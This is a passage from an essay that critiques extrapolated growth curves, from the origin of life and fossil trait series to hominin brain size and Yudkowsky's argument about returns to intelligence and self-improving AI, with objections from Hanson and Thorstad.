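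Critics also disputed the choice of points. Sharov left out plants because they have many duplicated genes and because he wanted the groups whose genomes had grown fastest. Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, calls this cherry-picking and expects plants and fungi to scramble the graph. But adding thale cress, the one plant Sharov discusses, moves the origin only from 9.7 to 10.0 billion years ago. He puts its functional genome at about a third of a mammal's. The choice of bacterium matters more. For the oldest point, Sharov used the smallest prokaryote genomes known in 2006, which belong to parasites. With the gut bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is about eight times as large, the line reaches one base pair about 13 billion years ago, close to the age of the universe.

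Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, allowed for errors in the dates. Such errors flatten a fitted line and push its starting point too far back. To correct for this, they multiplied the slope by

λ = 1 + σ_w² / σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical dating error and σ_b is the spread of the groups' true dates. With 0.5 and 1.36 billion years, λ is about 1.14, and the best estimate moves from 9.5 to 8.5 billion years ago. The new 95% interval just reaches the age of the Earth, so they conclude that the data are consistent with life starting here.

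That interval is too wide to be convincing. It would also allow mammals a functional genome of 100,000 base pairs, although the measured figure is almost 5,000 times larger. A dating error of 500 million years changes the expected genome size by only a factor of about three. Most of the width comes instead from a term containing σ_b, the spread of the dates. The lack of data from before 3.5 billion years ago is a better reason to doubt the early origin.

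Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, repeated the exercise with seven measures, including genome length, cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell. Extending the trends back to very simple molecules gave an average origin of 8.6 billion years ago, with a standard deviation of 1.0 billion. The seven estimates aren't fully independent, because the measures share many of the same organisms and dates. Most of the lines also end at a molecule of similar size, about 33 amino acids or the 100 letters of genetic code that specify them. Juckett calls the analysis speculative and lists constant growth from early chemistry to the present among its assumptions, so the results can't test whether growth was constant.

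### A peak after the last data point

Forecasters have made equally bold predictions from historical milestones. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams predicted from the doubling of coal extraction that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil draws an exponential curve from the first chemical structures to a merger of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses similar data to argue that complexity is now at its peak and about to decline.

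Modis collected 128 events, mainly from four lists. One came from the astronomer Carl Sagan, one from the biochemist Paul Boyer, one from Modis and a colleague, and one from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He grouped the events into 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. Nobody can measure the complexity of human society directly, so he assumed that all 14 were equally important and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. This gives

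complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

The internet milestone, in 1995, came 28 years before AI, so with a constant of 1, its value is 1/28, or 0.036. Modis then fitted the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these values, with the milestone's number instead of its date on the horizontal axis. The fit has an R² of 0.985 and puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with longer and longer gaps after that.

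AI has no value yet because the milestone after it hasn't happened, so Modis fitted the curve to 13 points. The fitted curve peaks at 13.75, after the last of these points. All the data therefore lie on the rising side, and the decline comes from the formula, like the fall in Yakovenko's population curve. The high R² also gives little support to the overall shape, because the earliest values are thousands of times smaller than the latest and hardly affect R². Modis acknowledges that the six most recent milestones largely determine the forecast, which comes from a curve with three adjustable parameters.

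The last point depends on the date chosen for AI's arrival. If Modis had chosen 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest, the gap after the internet would be 17 years and the value would be 0.059. That is about 50% above the fitted peak, and the points would still be rising steeply. His error bars reflect the spread of dates within each group of events, but he did not estimate systematic errors, such as a tendency to remember recent events better than old ones. He accepts that this tendency alone could make milestones seem to come faster and faster, but he thinks it has little effect on the most important ones.

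### Three models of fossil change

Palaeontologists have hundreds of fossil series, each of which follows one trait of a species through layers of rock, so they can ask how often each kind of curve fits. They had argued about this since 1972, when Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species mostly stay the same and change in short bursts. Both sides often cited the same fossils. Hunt, in *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, replaced the verbal descriptions with three statistical models:

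- Directional change: each step between samples is random, but the average step is not zero. The model has two parameters, the mean and the variance of the steps.
- Random walk: the average step is zero, so only the variance is adjustable.
- Stasis: the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. The parameters are that value and the variance around it.

Hunt ranked the models with a version of Akaike's criterion corrected for small samples. If a model scores Δ points worse than the best one, its weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2). Across 251 series from 53 lineages, directional change fit best in 5%, the random walk in 49% and stasis in 46%. Two later compilations, of 709 and 450 series, found directional change in 9% and 12%. These figures for directional change are probably too high, because palaeontologists prefer to document species that changed. Someone who fits a trend line to a fossil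 series without trying other models therefore assumes the least common of the three patterns.

More than one model often remains plausible after the ranking. One team described a series of trilobites as changing in a pulse, while another author cited it as an example of gradual change. For this series, Hunt found a weight of 51% for a single sudden shift, 38% for a random walk, 12% for directional change and almost nothing for stasis.

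A ranking also depends on which models are compared. About 5,000 fossils from a former lake, dated to within 250 years, show sticklebacks losing much of their bony armour. Other evidence suggested that natural selection was responsible, but numerous tests for a steady trend found none. Selection towards a new optimum should produce fast change that slows as the fish approach it. When Hunt and colleagues added a model of this pattern, it received more than 99% of the weight against a random walk.

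Sampling error and uneven spacing also make fossil series harder to interpret. On average, sampling error accounted for 44% of the variation in Hunt's series. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, finds that with realistic errors the estimated variance of the steps is often negative. Researchers then have to set it to zero, which may lead them to overestimate or underestimate the trend. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes simulated rock layers in which neighbouring samples can be less than a thousand years apart or more than half a million.

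### When the best-ranked model is still wrong

A ranking always puts some model first, even if none of the models describes the data. In 2018 palaeontologists examined 572 fossil series and found that the stasis model ranked first for 263. They then checked whether those 263 series looked like the output of that model. Only 172 did, so in about a third of the cases the stasis model ranked first without describing the data adequately.

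For example, suppose a series of 20 shell samples averages 20 mm in its older half and 21.5 mm in its younger half, with a random scatter of 1 mm and negligible measurement error. A random walk fits badly, because neighbouring samples differ almost as much as distant ones. In a typical series like this, stasis gets about 80% of the weight. But if the shells had fluctuated around one fixed length, a difference this large between the two halves would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 series. The correct description, two periods of stasis with a jump between them, was not among the candidates.

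Passing the check also did not confirm the usual explanation of stasis, which is that species drift randomly around a fixed optimum. If they did, traits should vary more in small populations, but in the 172 series that passed, the variation was unrelated to rough indicators of population size.

### Different histories with the same likelihood

More data can't always distinguish between candidate growth curves. Biologists use evolutionary trees of living species, with branching dates inferred from DNA, to estimate how fast species formed and died out. In 2020 Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell proved that infinitely many histories of these rates give any such tree exactly the same likelihood.

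Let λ be the rate at which a species splits in two, μ the rate at which it dies out, and τ the time before the present. Both rates can change over time but are the same for all species alive at once. The argument has four steps:

1. A tree of living species shows only lineages that survived. If E is the probability that a lineage alive at time τ has no living descendants, the visible branching rate is λ_p = λ × (1 − E).
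2. The tree's likelihood depends on λ and μ only through λ_p.
3. The equation for how E changes over time gives λ − μ + (1/λ) × dλ/dτ = λ_p + (1/λ_p) × dλ_p/dτ. The tree contains information about the right-hand side only.
4. A researcher can therefore choose almost any extinction history μ and solve the equation for the λ that goes with it. Every such pair has the same λ_p and the same likelihood.

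Suppose a group has 1,000 living species and a constant λ_p of 0.1 per million years. With no extinction, λ is also 0.1 throughout. With a constant extinction rate of 0.1, the equation gives λ = 0.2 / (1 + e^(−0.2τ)).

| | No extinction | Extinction rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speciation rate 20 million years ago | 0.1 | 0.196 |
| Speciation rate today | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Species 20 million years ago | 135 | 266 |
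| Of these, lineages with living descendants | 135 | 135 |
| Species in 20 million years at today's rates | 7,400 | 1,000 |

In the first history the group is still growing exponentially, and in the second it has stopped. A larger tree would not help tell them apart, because both predict the same branching pattern at every date.

Some biologists replied that researchers seldom need to consider every possible history. Hélène Morlon and colleagues argued for comparing a few hypotheses chosen in advance, or for giving lower probability to rates that fluctuate without a reason. Brandon Legried and Jonathan Terhorst proved that a tree does determine the rates if each rate stays constant within a limited number of periods. In the example, this restriction keeps the history without extinction and excludes the other, whose speciation rate changes continuously. The restriction comes from the researcher's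 assumption about which rates count as regular, not from the tree.

Researchers can still test λ_p itself, since all the equivalent histories share it. Fossils could provide further evidence because they include extinct species, but biologists disagree about how much they help.

### Brain size in human ancestors

Trends are rare, but human ancestors look like an exception. In 2018 Andrew Du and colleagues found that brain volume across all hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, was consistent with a gradual increase. Between 64% and 88% of the increase took place within lineages, depending on how many species are recognised. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones disappearing. The increase within lineages was so slow that it probably combined short episodes of selection with long periods of little change.

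Whether such a series looks like a trend depends on the time scale. *Through Time and Across Traits* separates direction, which depends on the average step, from the size of the fluctuations. Suppose the average step is a fifth of the steps' standard deviation. Brain size then falls in 42% of single steps, but the chance of a net decline is 16% over 25 steps and 2% over 100. A few neighbouring fossils would look like noise even if the whole series looked like steady growth. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* applies Hunt's models to skull size in our own genus.

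### Which curves Yudkowsky excludes

Yudkowsky uses this record to argue that returns on cognitive investment did not diminish sharply as humans evolved. He rules out two kinds of growth curve.

On the first curve, each gain in intelligence requires many times more evolution than the last. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* therefore took about 2.3 million years. If the step to *Homo sapiens* had needed ten times as long, it would have taken 23 million years, but it took about 1.6 million.

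On the second, steady gains in intelligence require exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees'. Evolution also improved how brains work, but the gain in intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky adds that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have enlarged them only if the benefit of extra size had increased. Better mental "software" must therefore have made extra hardware more useful. An AI could use its gains to improve both its software and its hardware, which human ancestors could not do deliberately.

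He himself raises an obvious objection, that the three names are arbitrary points in the fossil record and the second step may have been a much smaller advance than the first. He answers that brain sizes, tools and other remains look as if progress was steady or slightly accelerating, though this is a judgement about graphs rather than a calculation.

The first exclusion also depends on the curve's starting date. Suppose ability grows with the logarithm of time since the first vertebrate brains, about 520 million years ago. This curve has sharply diminishing returns, yet it predicts almost equal times for two equal steps among hominins, because four million years is a small part of the total. It therefore passes Yudkowsky's test. It also implies that animals advanced about 90 times as far in the preceding 260 million years as hominins did in their four million. Most people would find that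 absurd, but ruling it out requires a scale of ability that covers both fish and humans.

We also can't use the fossils to test returns separately from selection pressure. If competition between groups made intelligence more and more valuable, the rising pressure could have hidden diminishing returns.

### The effect of being the observers

Only a sufficiently intelligent species can study how intelligence evolved, so even if the process almost always fails, observers will find that it succeeded in their own past. Yudkowsky discusses this problem and relies on a result that the economist Robin Hanson worked out in the 1990s.

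Suppose intelligence requires n difficult steps in a fixed order within a time T, and each step takes much longer than T on average. A step with an average wait of m then has a probability of about dt/m of happening in any short interval dt, early or late. Every sequence of dates is therefore about equally likely, with a probability proportional to 1/(m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ). On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are spread like n random points between 0 and T. The average gap is T/(n + 1), however hard each step was.

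With five such steps in five billion years, the average gap is about 830 million years, and the chance that a particular gap is shorter than five million years is 0.5%. One of these steps is therefore unlikely to have occurred in the short hominin period. Yudkowsky concludes that a very improbable event, such as the origin of life, may have come earlier, but that the path from *Australopithecus* to humans was probably about as easy as it looks.

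Another selection bias remains. We study hominin brains closely because they belong to our own lineage, which produced the most intelligent species. Among 1,000 lineages whose brain size follows a random walk, the highest will typically finish more than three standard deviations above its starting point. A test of that lineage alone would show a clear trend. To correct for this, a forecaster would also have to include the lineages that did not become intelligent.

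### Objections from Hanson and Thorstad

Hanson, who has debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky since 2008, attributes much of humanity's advantage to culture. Once people could reliably copy one another's discoveries, innovations accumulated across populations. On this view, human achievement depended on how many minds there were and how well they shared knowledge, so it doesn't measure the return on improving a single brain. Hanson also argues that capable minds contain a great many separate pieces of useful knowledge, so one improved design is unlikely to produce a sudden gain.

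Culture weakens the argument from brain size less, because that argument concerns the resources evolution had to use rather than what people achieved. But culture gives another reason why larger brains became more valuable. A brain that can learn from thousands of other people benefits more from extra capacity, even if its ability to improve its own design doesn't grow.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring a long run of self-improvement from past growth. One reason is that ideas tend to become harder to find. For example, keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow any process that depends on many inputs. Yudkowsky responds to figures like the one for Moore's Law by arguing that the researchers' brains did not improve during those decades, whereas a self-improving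 AI's would.

The hominin record can't settle whether the curve is exponential or logistic, because it covers only about a threefold increase in brain volume. A logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential when it is far below its ceiling, so a limit at ten times the human level would have left almost no trace in the fossils. Yudkowsky's second exclusion still holds against the claim that returns had already collapsed below the human level.

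Yudkowsky proposed a formal test but did not carry it out. A researcher applying it would need numbers for selection pressure and hominin ability at each stage, and a prior over pairs of curves. The later models of self-improving AI use evidence from AI research instead of fossils, and the estimate of returns that Li and colleagues used rules out neither explosive nor slower growth.
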